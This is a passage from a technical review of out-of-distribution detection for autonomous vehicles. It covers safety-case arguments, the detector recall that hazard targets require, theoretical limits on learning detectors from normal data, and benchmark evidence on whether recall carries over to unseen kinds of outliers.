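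The evidence holds only under narrow conditions. SMIRK's operational design domain is a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Its engineers took the possible non-pedestrian objects from the simulator's catalogue. A real road has no such catalogue, and the paper warns that a simulator particularly limits the validity of negative examples such as these. The detector is also inactive for objects closer than 10 metres because its results there were unreliable.

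SMIRK shows that a team can write a complete argument around an OOD detector, and that doing so reveals drawbacks that a recall figure would not. The argument works without a claim about unanticipated novelty largely because the simulated world contains very little that anyone could fail to anticipate.

### Trading coverage for fewer errors

Jens Henriksson, who designed SMIRK's OOD detector, proposes a requirement that doesn't mention outliers at all. Henriksson (2023), in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, measures how much of the input a system accepts and how wrong it is on the part it accepts. The share accepted is the coverage. For a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, the risk is

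1 − (area where prediction and correct label agree) / (area that either of them covers).

Lowering the detector's threshold makes the system reject more pixels. If the detector tends to reject pixels the system has misclassified, risk falls along with coverage. Safety engineers can set limits for both and check whether any threshold satisfies them.

In Henriksson's example, the requirements are a risk of at most 0.05 and a coverage of at least 50%. Without the detector, the network exceeds the risk limit. Rejecting the most unfamiliar pixels lowers the risk to 0.05 at a coverage of 62%, so the network meets both requirements. If the risk limit were 0.02, no threshold would be strict enough. Henriksson then gives the engineers three options: revise the requirement, train the network further or reduce the operational design domain.

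This is a more honest use of a detector than quoting its AUROC, because a detector can fail the requirement, and rejecting the wrong pixels doesn't help it pass. However, the curve in the example comes from the network's training images, so the risk on new images would probably be higher. The vehicle also has to handle the 38% of pixels it has rejected. If they lie on the road ahead, a low risk on the remaining pixels does little to make the vehicle safe.

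Engineers could measure risk and coverage on a random sample of road images, and the result would apply to later driving of the same kind. But risk and coverage are averages, so a novelty that covers a few hundred pixels once in 10,000 hours would hardly change them. A car could meet the requirement and still miss every such object.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI in road vehicles that supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the process it sets out for manufacturers. Engineers derive the AI system's safety requirements from the vehicle's and link each one to requirements on the data. They test the AI system both alone and inside the larger system. After release they continue to monitor it, and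 they must approve it again whenever they change it.

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm illustrate this with a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A component checks whether the car is inside the feature's operational design domain. If the component mistakes a similar road beside a motorway for the motorway, the car may offer the feature where it can't drive safely. Their example requirements include at least 99% correct classifications and at most one false classification in ten hours of driving.

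These two requirements differ greatly. Five classifications a second add up to 180,000 in ten hours, so 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 false ones. This illustrates Hodge and colleagues' warning about 99% performance.

Abbaspour and colleagues then compare the measured risk with a target for the vehicle, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, engineers tighten the requirements, for example by raising the minimum confidence the component needs to keep the feature on from 0.80 to 0.85. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 km. To meet the target, at most one in 1,000 of these mistakes can lead to an undesired event, and the manufacturer needs evidence for that as well.

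The same procedure would require a manufacturer to explain what an OOD detector's recall contributes to the safety of the car, but it wouldn't supply the missing evidence about novelty. Engineers can test their component on both sides of the motorway's end because they know where it is, but they have no such boundary to test for things nobody has thought of. Abbaspour and colleagues give no required recall for OOD detectors.

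### How much recall a hazard target requires

A calculation for a whole vehicle shows what a smaller claim would have to achieve. Suppose the car meets 0.0001 novelties per hour, or one every 10,000 hours, a rate that would have to come from field data. One missed novelty in ten causes a hazard, and the target is at most 0.000001 hazards per hour. If the fallback copes with every novelty that the detector flags, the hazard rate is

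novelties per hour × (1 − recall) × share of missed novelties that cause a hazard.

| Recall on novelty | Hazards per hour | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| No credit for the detector | 0.00001 | 10 times too high |
| 50% | 0.000005 | 5 times too high |
| 58% | 0.0000042 | 4.2 times too high |
| 90% | 0.000001 | Just met |
| 97% | 0.0000003 | Met, with a margin of about 3 |

The car needs 90% recall on novelty. Its detector flagged 97% of the outliers in the test, which would be enough if its recall on novelty were the same. But if the test set resembles only 60% of novelty, recall could be as low as 58%, the lower limit found earlier. The detector would then miss about four times as much novelty as the target allows.

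Even full transfer may not be enough. Suppose the fallback handles only 90% of flagged novelties, and the rest cause hazards as often as missed ones do. The car then handles 97% × 90%, or about 87%, of novelties, and the hazard rate is about 0.0000013 per hour, which is above the target. With this fallback, the detector would need 100% recall to meet the target.

A manufacturer that takes no credit for the detector has to reduce the hazard rate tenfold in other ways. It can restrict the operational design domain so that the car meets fewer novelties, or it can make missed novelties less harmful. Either also reduces the recall that the car needs:

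| Novelties per hour | Missed novelties that cause a hazard | Recall needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.00005 | 10% | 80% |
| 0.00005 | 5% | 60% |
| 0.00002 | 5% | None |
| 0.00001 | 10% | None |
| 0.0001 | 1% | None |

Restricting the domain limits where the system is useful, as Hodge and colleagues point out. It can also make each missed novelty more dangerous. A car that drives only on motorways may meet half as many novelties per hour, but at higher speeds each one it misses may be twice as likely to cause a hazard, which would leave the risk per hour unchanged. The car must also recognise when it is leaving the domain, which is the task that goes wrong in the hands-off example.

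Some measures that reduce harm have an advantage over the detector because they work without recognising anything as unfamiliar. A car at 30 km/h has 36% of the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h, whatever it hits. A car that stays further from every truck is less likely to be struck by a plate of ice falling from one, even if its engineers never thought of ice. A car that slows down whenever its radar detects a solid object in the lane doesn't need the detector to flag a mattress in the camera image as unfamiliar, although it will also slow down for some harmless objects.

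These measures still need evidence, because the figure of one hazard per ten missed novelties and the reduced figure of one in a hundred are both claims about events nobody anticipated. Braking distances and collision energies give engineers some basis for estimating the reduction across many kinds of object, but a score on chosen outliers does not.

A manufacturer that takes no credit for the detector can still keep it in the vehicle. The detector may prevent accidents that the safety case never counts, and engineers can study the recordings it flags. But the manufacturer must still count the hazards from its false alarms, as SMIRK's engineers did with missed pedestrians. The manufacturer could also take partial credit. If field recordings showed that at least 60% of novelties resembled the tested outliers closely enough for the measured recall to apply, it could claim about 58% recall on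 novelty overall. The other measures would then have to reduce the hazard rate by a factor of 4.2 instead of 10.

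## What must be assumed about unknown inputs before any guarantee holds

Even a claim of partial credit depends on how novelty on the road relates to the inputs a manufacturer has already collected. Several learning theorists have proved that no detector works against every possible source of outliers. Other theorems show that detection is possible under certain assumptions about the outliers, so any guarantee depends heavily on whether those assumptions are reasonable for a road.

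### Outliers that score like normal inputs

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, treat a detector as a statistical test that scores a single input to determine whether it came from the distribution P of normal inputs or from some other distribution Q. They state in Proposition 1 that for any such test there are distributions Q, different from P, on which the test does no better than chance, because its recall equals its false alarm rate at every threshold.

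Suppose, for example, that the normal data consist of ten items, A to J, each with a probability of 10%, and the detector uses an item's probability as its score. An outlier source always produces C. Every input scores 10%, whether normal or an outlier, so any threshold flags everything or nothing. Recall and the false alarm rate are therefore either both 100% or both zero.

The developer could change the score so that the detector flags C and passes the other nine items. It would then catch every outlier from this source, with a false alarm rate of 10%. But if another source emitted C one time in ten and D the rest of the time, the detector would catch 10% of that source's outliers, the same as the false alarm rate.

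The general proof works the same way. A score reduces each input to one number, so many different inputs share a score. We can change the normal distribution by making some inputs more common and others with the same score rarer, while keeping the total share of inputs at each score unchanged. The new distribution then has exactly the same distribution of scores as the original, so every threshold flags the same share of both.

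The proof requires only that different normal inputs share scores, which is hard to avoid when a detector turns a million pixels into one number. It applies however the developers trained the detector, so outlier exposure doesn't avoid the problem. For the car, a source that the detector couldn't tell from ordinary traffic would be a mix of strange objects to which the classifier gives 0.98, 0.95 and so on in the same proportions.

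The proposition covers only tests of one input at a time. Someone who saw C 20 times in a row would know that something was wrong, because ten equally likely items produce 20 of the same item in a row only about once in 10¹⁹ tries. But checking for repeats is little help to a car, which has to react to the first mattress.

A source that emits only C arguably isn't novel, since C is a normal item. *GradPCA* (2025) proves a similar theorem and concludes that developers should define unfamiliar inputs by the support of the normal data, the region where normal inputs can occur. An outlier is then something that normal driving would never produce. This definition excludes the source that always emits C, but it assumes that the novelties of interest lie outside the support. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath find this assumption reasonable for pairs such as animal photographs and house numbers, but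 they call it "untestable" because no finite sample shows everything that normal data could contain.

Even if the assumption is true, a detector may not benefit from it. Suppose there are a million equally likely normal images and 10,000 outliers that never occur among them. A model of the normal data mistakenly gives 1% of its total probability to the outliers. Each outlier then gets a probability of 0.000001, and each normal image gets 0.00000099. The model describes normal data almost perfectly but ranks every outlier as more normal than every normal image.

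Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath suspect that errors of this kind explain some well-known failures. They trained a generative model on pictures of clothing and used its probabilities to detect handwritten digits, and the AUROC was 0.097. When they also trained the model to give digits a low probability, the AUROC rose to 1.000 and the model fit the clothing pictures almost as well as before. The network could therefore separate digits from clothing, but ordinary training on clothing hadn't produced that separation.

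### Learning a detector from normal data

Proposition 1 concerns a finished detector. Theorists also ask whether some training procedure could find a good detector for whichever outliers turn up, given enough normal data. They measure a detector by its risk, the share of inputs it misjudges. If a share α of inputs are outliers, the risk is

α × (1 − recall) + (1 − α) × false alarm rate.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, call OOD detection learnable if some procedure, trained only on normal data, approaches the lowest risk that any available detector could achieve as that data grows. It must do so for every pairing of normal data and outliers in a stated family, at a rate that does not depend on the pairing. The choice of family matters because a procedure that works for mattresses but not for ice plates fails if the family includes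 both.

They derive a necessary condition. Leaving aside mistakes about which normal class an input belongs to, it is

lowest risk = α × lowest miss rate + (1 − α) × lowest false alarm rate.

Each of the three minima may come from a different detector. The condition therefore requires a single detector that comes arbitrarily close to the best possible result on both outliers and normal inputs.

The ten items do not satisfy this condition. The right-hand side is zero because a detector that passes everything has no false alarms, and one that flags C has no misses when the source always emits C, but no detector achieves both. If half of all inputs are outliers, flagging C gives a risk of 5% and passing it gives 50%. If only 1% are outliers, flagging C gives 9.9% and passing it gives 1%. Flagging C is the better choice only when α is above about 9%, and normal training data contain no information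 about α.

Overlap between normal inputs and outliers causes this conflict. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable when the family includes every possible pairing, unless the developer has so few detectors to choose from that there is nothing to learn. They then restrict the family to pairings that don't overlap, and learning can still be impossible. Their theorem for this case applies when three things are true of the available detectors:

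- For every input, at least one detector flags it.
- There is no limit on how many different inputs a detector can accept.
- The detectors have a finite VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs that they can divide into "normal" and "unfamiliar" in every possible way.

Neural networks of a fixed size usually meet the last condition, a finite VC dimension. In ordinary learning, with examples of both kinds, this condition guarantees that enough data will produce a good classifier, but the guarantee does not hold when the training data contain no outliers. Measuring success by AUROC instead of risk leads to similar impossibility theorems.

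One assumption that can allow a guarantee is that the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images are finite in number, so a detector could in principle memorise all the normal ones and flag the rest. But there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so this kind of learnability has no practical use for a camera.

### Why a gap between the two kinds has to have a size

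*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability. Under uniform learnability, the developer can state in advance how many normal samples will suffice, whatever the data turn out to be. The non-uniform version lets the procedure use a stopping rule instead, so the number may depend on the data. A manufacturer would prefer uniform learnability because it can't otherwise budget for data collection in advance.

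They show that even the weaker kind is impossible if the developer assumes only that normal inputs and outliers don't overlap. For example, normal inputs might be spread evenly between 0 and 1, except for a gap one millionth wide, and the outlier source might always emit a point inside that gap. A thousand normal samples leave spaces of about one thousandth between neighbours, so they don't reveal where the real gap is. A detector that accepts points in these spaces may accept the outlier, while one that flags them will flag nearly all new normal inputs.

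More data don't help, since an even narrower gap is always possible. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that for every procedure there is a non-overlapping pairing on which the average risk is at least α(1 − α), where α is the share of outliers. With 10% outliers, this is 9%. A detector that never flags anything has a risk of 10%, so no procedure can guarantee an improvement of more than one percentage point. The proof also disproves a conjecture from an earlier version of the work by Fang and colleagues, using detectors with a VC dimension of just 1.

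A guarantee is possible if the developer knows a minimum distance τ between any normal input and any outlier. Nothing within τ of a training image can then be an outlier, so a detector that accepts inputs within τ of some training image and flags all others will miss no outliers. Its false alarms become rarer as the training images cover more of the normal region.

Garov and Chaudhuri can also fix the number of samples in advance if the developer knows the diameter R of the normal region, the greatest distance between two normal inputs. In n dimensions they divide the space around the region into fewer than M = (2√n × R / τ)ⁿ small cubes, each narrow enough that one sample vouches for the whole cube. To keep both the false alarm rate and the chance of failure below 5%, it is enough to draw

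(M / 0.05) × ln(M / 0.05)

samples. If the normal region is ten times as wide as the minimum distance, the numbers are:

| Dimensions | Normal samples that suffice |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 155,000 |
| 3 | about 11 million |
| 5 | about 79 billion |
| 10 | about 9 × 10²⁰ |

Real data may need far fewer points, because they seldom fill all the dimensions. Still, the table shows why developers look for a compact description of each image before they measure distances. *Geometry over Density* (2026) reduces each image to two numbers and estimates that about 400 reference points cover the resulting region. It adds that if the reduction loses the difference between normal inputs and outliers, no amount of sampling can restore it.

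A smooth density can replace the minimum distance. Density here means how thickly a source spreads its inputs over the space, and smoothness limits how fast it can change:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C × |x − y|^γ,

where the developer knows the constants C and γ. Suppose the outliers have a smooth density and never coincide with normal inputs. Their density is then zero at every normal input and can rise only gradually around it. In one dimension, with C = 2 and γ = 1, at most 0.02% of outliers lie within 0.01 of a given normal input. The detector can therefore accept small neighbourhoods around the training images and miss few outliers. If the normal data have the smooth density instead, they must thin out near any outlier, and the detector can accept only regions where training images are plentiful.

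| Assumption, besides no overlap | Learnable if the data decide the sample size? | Learnable with a sample size fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Known minimum distance | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum diameter |
| Smooth density of known smoothness | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| Convex normal region, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| Convex normal region, and normal data with a density | Yes | No |

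A region is convex if it contains every point between any two of its members. Convexity would be an odd assumption for raw images, since the midpoint between two street scenes is a double exposure. Smoothness is a less odd assumption, but it excludes a source that keeps producing the same input, such as the one that always emits C.

Other guarantees need stronger assumptions. In *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, Morteza and Li (2021) assume that each normal class forms a bell-shaped cluster with the same spread, and that the outliers form one more such cluster. They derive a score that ranks inputs exactly by the density of the normal data, and show that detection improves as the distance between the clusters grows and worsens with more dimensions or classes.

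On real images, the score did better than the energy score on CIFAR-100 but worse on CIFAR-10. When 95% of normal images passed, it missed 57.0% of outliers on CIFAR-100, while the energy score missed 73.6%. On CIFAR-10 it missed 37.2%, and the energy score missed 33.0%. Evidently, a score that is ideal under its assumptions can do worse than one that isn't when real images don't follow those assumptions closely.

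*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) assumes outright that the average scores of normal inputs and outliers differ by at least Δ. If the scores of normal inputs have a standard deviation of σ, a threshold halfway between the two averages gives a false alarm rate of at most 4σ²/Δ². With Δ = 1 and σ = 0.1, that is 4%. The calculation is sound, but the developer has no value of Δ for a novelty that nobody has imagined.

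### The no-free-lunch theorem and the cautious detector

A minimum distance alone isn't enough for the developer to set the sample size in advance. Garov and Chaudhuri explain this with a version of the no-free-lunch theorem, the result that no learning method does well on every problem.

Suppose there are 300 possible road scenes, of which 200 are normal and 100 are outliers, but the developer doesn't know which are which. A sample of 100 normal scenes reveals at most 100 of the 200, so at least 200 scenes remain unseen, and each of these is equally likely to be an outlier. If the detector flags a share p of the unseen scenes, its average recall is p and its average false alarm rate is at least p/2. Its average risk is therefore at least the smaller of α and (1 − α)/2, where α is the share of test inputs that are outliers. When 10% are outliers, the average risk is at least 10%, which is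 the risk of a detector that never flags anything.

Collecting all 200 normal scenes would solve this particular problem. The theorem applies when the family includes problems of this kind with ever more scenes, so that any sample size the developer chooses is too small for some of them. Scenes can all be more than τ apart and still be unlimited in number, so the developer also needs a limit on how far the normal region extends.

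Garov and Chaudhuri define a detector that is as cautious as possible. It considers every pairing in the family that could have produced the training data, and accepts an input only if none of the outlier sources in those pairings could produce it. If the true pairing belongs to the family, the detector has 100% recall, so its only errors are false alarms.

How many normal inputs a detector must flag to be sure of catching every outlier depends on what the developer assumes. If the developer assumes only that outliers and normal inputs don't overlap, any new image could be an outlier, so the detector must flag everything except exact copies of training images. If the developer also knows a minimum distance between outliers and normal inputs, the detector can accept any image closer than that to a training image. If the normal region is known to be convex, the detector can accept any image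 that lies between training images.

Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, study the same strategy under another name. Their learner sees only examples from an unknown region and accepts only inputs that lie in every candidate region containing those examples. Suppose the developer knows that normal inputs lie on one side of a straight line, but not where the line runs. This problem is easy with examples from both sides, but a cautious learner that sees only normal examples can accept just the smallest convex polygon containing them. If the normal inputs lie on a circle, nearly every new normal input falls outside the polygon and raises a false alarm.

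This family of straight lines has a small VC dimension, but no learner can guarantee success on it from normal examples alone. Ben-David and colleagues also find families with a finite VC dimension that remain unlearnable even when the sample size may depend on the data. They cite earlier work in which a mild smoothness condition makes all families of finite VC dimension learnable, which agrees with the results of Garov and Chaudhuri.

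### What the theorems leave open

The sceptics can conclude that the missing step in the manufacturer's argument is unavoidable, because no improvement in training or scoring will produce a detector whose recall holds for every source of outliers. Anyone who claims a guaranteed recall on novelty has therefore assumed something about that novelty, whether or not they say so. Fang and colleagues similarly argue that developers "should not expect a universally working" algorithm.

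The theorems describe the worst source of outliers in a family, as if an opponent had studied the detector and picked the outliers to defeat it. They don't show that detectors fail on the road, where a mattress that falls off a truck hasn't been chosen to exploit a classifier. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data have helpful properties and because benchmarks resemble average cases more than worst ones. They propose studying average risk instead, though this would require specifying which outliers are likely, and how likely they are.

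Those who believe that broad outlier sets teach a general ability can also find support in a theorem by Fang and colleagues. It applies when the family contains only a limited number of normal distributions, such as a developer's few fixed datasets. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each normal distribution, a single detector comes close to the best possible result against all the outlier sources paired with that distribution. Defenders of outlier exposure are in effect claiming that such a detector exists for novelties on the road. The theorem is consistent with this claim but provides no way to test it.

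The guarantees from unlabelled field data don't need a minimum distance, only future novelty from the same source as the recorded novelty.

A single test outlier closer than τ to a normal image disproves the assumed minimum distance, but 1,000 outliers that are all further away don't show that the next kind will be too. *Learning to Test* (2026) proves a general version of this for systems whose behaviour depends on their surroundings. Two systems can behave identically in every situation for which a tester has results, even though only one is acceptable in its new setting. Because their results are the same, no statistical test can reject the unacceptable system more often than the acceptable one.

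In the car example, two detectors might flag the same 970 of 1,000 test images, while one catches every ice plate and the other none. Telling them apart requires something besides the test results, such as an understanding of how each detector computes its score.

The cautious detector does suggest a more modest claim. Suppose 98% of new normal images lie within 5 units of a training image, on whatever scale the developer uses. A detector that accepts only inputs within that distance has a measured false alarm rate of 2%, and by construction it flags every input farther away. The manufacturer can guarantee that those inputs will be flagged without any test on outliers, but it still doesn't know how many of the novelties on the road are that far away.

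### Distances between road scenes

Some novel images are very far from any normal image when distance is measured in raw pixels. For example, a black-and-white road camera might produce images of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. The distance between two images can be measured as the square root of the summed squared differences in brightness. If a boldly patterned plastic bag blows over the lens, the resulting image might differ from even the most similar road image by 50 levels in almost every pixel, a distance of about 72,000.

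If a plate of ice on a truck's roof covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each by 100 levels, the image moves by 2,000 units. If the whole scene brightens by two levels, as when a thin cloud passes, the image moves by 2,880. The hazard therefore changes the image less than a brightening that few people would notice.

The pixel distance also shrinks as the truck gets further away. At twice the range, the plate covers 10 by 10 pixels and changes the image by 1,000 units, and far enough away it fits within a single pixel. A developer could require detection only within a certain range, which would give objects of this size and contrast a minimum pixel distance. But a detector that accepts only images within 1,000 units of a training image would reject a normal scene after a brightness change of one level. A minimum pixel distance small enough to include the ice plate would therefore make the car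 stop almost constantly.

Developers therefore usually measure distances between learned features, the numbers a neural network computes from an image before choosing a class. A network can learn to ignore brightness, which brings normal scenes closer together. Garov and Chaudhuri expect to find separation in the features of a suitably trained network, and *Geometry over Density* reports that its two numbers clearly separate normal images from outliers on several pairs of datasets. If the car's network had learned from thousands of kinds of objects, its features might place an elk well away from cars, trucks and cyclists.

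But a network may also learn features that leave out what makes an outlier different. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a network trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, because its training never required it to tell the two apart. A detector based on distances between features identified dogs as outliers with an AUROC of only 0.537. Training on the car's five classes likewise doesn't require a network to represent ice, because a truck with ice on its roof is still labelled a truck.

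*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes mathematically what happens if training preserves only the directions that help tell the normal classes apart. A change in any other direction then leaves the features almost unchanged. Two images that are far apart in pixels can therefore have nearly the same features, and the minimum feature distance between normal inputs and outliers shrinks towards zero.

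*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* also reports tests of how much information the features retain in four networks trained on ImageNet. For each network, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal images and outliers, an advantage no real detector has. The classifier still couldn't completely separate the two on the harder outlier sets. A more flexible classifier might have done better, so the result doesn't prove that the features overlap, but it suggests that a detector using simple distances would struggle.

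Even when the features did contain the difference between outliers and in-distribution inputs, the detector often failed to isolate the features that mattered. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space improved a distance-based detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the researchers needed the outliers to find those directions. The directions that worked best for one outlier set also made detection worse on others. A developer who selects features that separate known outliers may therefore make unknown ones harder to detect.

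## Whether recall carries over to kinds of outlier left out of the test

The impossibility theorems rule out a detector that works against every source of outliers, but they leave open whether recall on mattresses and animals carries over to the next strange object on a real road. Defenders of broad outlier sets expect it to, but sceptics doubt it. Researchers can test this by hiding some kinds of outlier until a detector is complete and then measuring its recall on them. Poor recall on the hidden kinds is evidence that recall does not carry over. But the researchers chose those kinds, so they are still known unknowns, and good recall shows only that it carried over between kinds somebody had thought of.

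### Tuning on one outlier set and testing on another

Shafaei and colleagues ran an early experiment of this sort, a three-dataset test, in 2019. They chose each detector's threshold and other settings using one set of outliers, then measured its accuracy on another set. For example, if the normal images were pictures of clothing, handwritten digits could be used for tuning and printed letters for testing. They tested each detector this way on 308 combinations of datasets. For comparison, they also ran the usual test, which tunes and measures on outliers from the same dataset, on 46 pairs.

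The usual test generally overstated accuracy most for the methods with the most freedom to adapt to the tuning outliers. The plain classifier that fell from near-perfect accuracy to 68% was an extreme case, because it was a whole network trained to separate the normal images from the tuning outliers and could fit any peculiarity of those outliers. A threshold on the softmax output has only one number to adjust, so it can fit very little.

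On larger images, the best method was ODIN, which rescales the classifier's outputs and slightly alters each image before scoring it. Its average accuracy was below 80%. Half of the images in each test were outliers, so a car's detector with 80% accuracy could have 80% recall but raise an alarm at one ordinary image in five. A much simpler method, which compares each image with its nearest neighbours in the training data, worked about as well as any other on images of 28 by 28 pixels, but its accuracy fell quickly towards chance on larger ones.

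These accuracy figures are out of date. The largest images measured 96 by 96 pixels, and the classifiers were trained only on the normal dataset, whereas many current detectors use networks pretrained on millions of other images. Comparing the two tests is still useful because it shows that a detector can score almost perfectly on the source used for tuning and do badly on another.

Accuracy on a new source can fall for two reasons. The score may rank the new outliers as familiar, in which case no threshold will help. Or the score may still separate them from normal images, but the threshold is in the wrong place.

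### Choosing a threshold for an unforeseen threat

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, studied the threshold separately. They combined three image datasets, two networks and four scoring methods into 24 monitors, and judged these by whether they rejected the network's wrong predictions, as Guérin and colleagues recommend. They tested each monitor against nine threats, one at a time: three sets of new classes, three changes of appearance (brightness, pixelation and blur), and three attacks that alter an image to mislead the network.

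The researchers left the scores alone and changed only the images they used to set the threshold:

| Images used to set the threshold | What the developer must know |
|---|---|
| Normal images only | Nothing about threats |
| Normal images and the target threat | The threat the monitor will face |
| Normal images and the eight other threats | Some threats, but not the one it will face |
| Normal images and all nine threats | The target threat, among many others |

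Normal images alone can be enough to set a threshold because the network misclassifies some of them. Dang and colleagues picked the best value using two measures: the g-mean, √(recall × (1 − false alarm rate)), and F1, which combines recall with the share of rejections that are justified. In 116 of 864 early experiments, tuning for F1 gave a threshold that rejected every image, so they balanced the numbers of right and wrong predictions before using F1.

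The threshold worked best when the developer had examples of the target threat. Without them, the best choice was to tune for the g-mean using normal images alone. Adding the eight other threats and tuning for F1 instead gave a lower g-mean and no significant difference in F1. The other threats did help when the researchers tuned for F1 both with and without them, so their effect depends on what the developer optimises. Adding the target to a collection that already included the eight other threats made no significant difference, because its images were a small part of the collection.

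An invented example shows why a mixture of threats can mislead. Suppose the car's developers tune the threshold on two generic threats. Some brightened images score up to 0.70, although the classifier still labels them correctly. Some maliciously altered images score only 0.10, although the classifier gets them wrong. The threshold must be about 0.70 to accept the bright images, but then the detector also accepts the mattress, which scores 0.59. It must be below 0.10 to catch the altered images, but then the detector flags more than 20% of normal images. Neither threshold is based on how mattresses score. Similarly, in the case that Dang and colleagues examined closely, tuning on generic threats set the threshold too high when they tuned for the g-mean and too low when they tuned for F1.

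The experiment is weaker evidence about strange objects than about threats in general, because when the target was a set of new classes, only two of the eight other threats also consisted of new classes. Tuning on 50 kinds of road debris might work better, and Dang and colleagues suggest trying more narrowly defined groups of threats. Their statistical tests compare ranks, so they show how consistently one choice beat another but not by how much. The result also doesn't refute outlier exposure, which changes the score through training instead of moving a threshold.

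### How much newer detectors vary

Detectors have improved a great deal since 2019, but their recall still depends heavily on the source of the outliers. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, took the 1,000 classes of ImageNet as normal and used a strong classifier that labels 91.5% of normal images correctly. They combined it with 21 detectors and reported the best detector for each outlier set. These are some of the results at a false alarm rate of 5%:

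| Outlier set | Outliers missed |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O, varied photographs | 5.8% |
| NINCO, checked by hand | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD, checked by hand | 18.8% |
| Places | 25.3% |
| Species | 40.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

Even this table overstates performance in practice, because a developer can't pick a different detector for each kind of novelty after seeing the results. The variation across sets is also too large to be sampling luck. Rozumnyi and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of the older sets, and the standard deviation of the results was less than 2 percentage points within a set but 13 to 16 points across sets. Testing only on plants would therefore have given a precise figure that was very misleading about other kinds of outlier.

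However, the 65% may not carry over to other kinds of outlier. The outliers in Fi-ImageNet-1k are 655 images that ImageNet's builders had mistakenly put in a normal class, so people had already confused every one of them with something familiar. More than half show a close relative of a normal class, such as another breed or a nearly identical instrument. An unfamiliar type of delivery vehicle might be as hard to detect as these images, but there is no reason to expect that a mattress would be.

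Obvious outliers can be hard too. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, tested 22 detectors on pictures from an industrial machine that sorts small objects. The normal classes were foods, and detectors that needed tuning got six kinds of non-food object for the purpose. The best detector compares patterns of activity in several layers of the network with the patterns for normal images. Its average results were:

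| Outliers | Missed at a 5% false alarm rate | Missed at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Other foods | 35.7% | 54.6% |
| Non-food objects | 19.8% | 36.9% |
| Unrelated photographs | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Artificial image faults | 0.4% | 2.4% |

Despite these averages, results on some individual kinds of outlier were very poor. When the normal classes were all types of almond, the same detector missed 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts at a 5% false alarm rate. A person could easily tell either from an almond. A tester who had left out wood pellets could not have inferred this problem from the detector's perfect score on unrelated photographs.

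### What audits found in the outlier sets

Some of the variation comes from faults in the test sets. *In or Out?* (2023), which introduced NINCO, found that in some popular outlier sets for ImageNet, more than half of the images contain an object from a normal class. If half of an outlier set actually shows normal objects such as trucks and cyclists, a detector that flags 95% of true outliers and 5% of normal images will have a measured recall of 50% instead of 95%. *In or Out?* reports that on cleaned sets, many detectors work better than researchers had thought, although many pairings of detector and classifier still failed simple artificial tests.

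Deciding what counts as an outlier takes a lot of work. An earlier project had relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and marked 474 as belonging to none of the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues had two annotators re-examine these, with a third to settle disagreements. The annotators confirmed 205 as outliers, found an object from a normal class in 197, and could not settle the remaining 72. Labels for road scenes, which may contain dozens of partly hidden objects, are unlikely to be more reliable.

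A detector can also look better than it is because outlier sets often differ from the normal images in style as well as content, and the detector may respond mainly to the style. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) tried to separate the two in *ImageNet-OOD*. To match the style of ImageNet's normal images, they took 31,807 images of 637 new classes from the same larger collection. They compared these with ImageNet-R, which shows familiar classes in unusual styles, such as drawings, and used an independent network to measure how far each image lay from the normal data. At similar distances, modern detectors responded more strongly to a familiar object in an unusual style than to a new object in an ordinary photograph.

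Enlarging part of a photograph of an ostrich had a similar effect. The classifier's confidence in "ostrich" fell only from 1.00 to 0.98, but two detectors ranked the enlarged image nearly 40% lower in familiarity against the new classes. Detectors also responded strongly to style when Yang and colleagues attached them to untrained networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing about any class, so the detectors' response to style can't be evidence of a general ability to recognize what is normal.

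Across nine detectors and 13 networks, the newer methods were hardly better than the largest softmax value at finding new classes. Their gains on earlier benchmarks came mostly from raising fewer alarms about normal images that the classifier had mislabelled. A detector that responds to image style could flag every mattress in pictures from the web but miss the same mattresses in footage from the car's own camera. It might also flag ordinary traffic after a change of lens.

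To avoid ambiguous labels, Yang and colleagues left all living things out of the clean set. That excludes animals, which are among the most obvious things for a car to encounter on the road. They also say they can't guarantee that results on *ImageNet-OOD* are valid for every safety-critical use.

### Objects that the detector never scores

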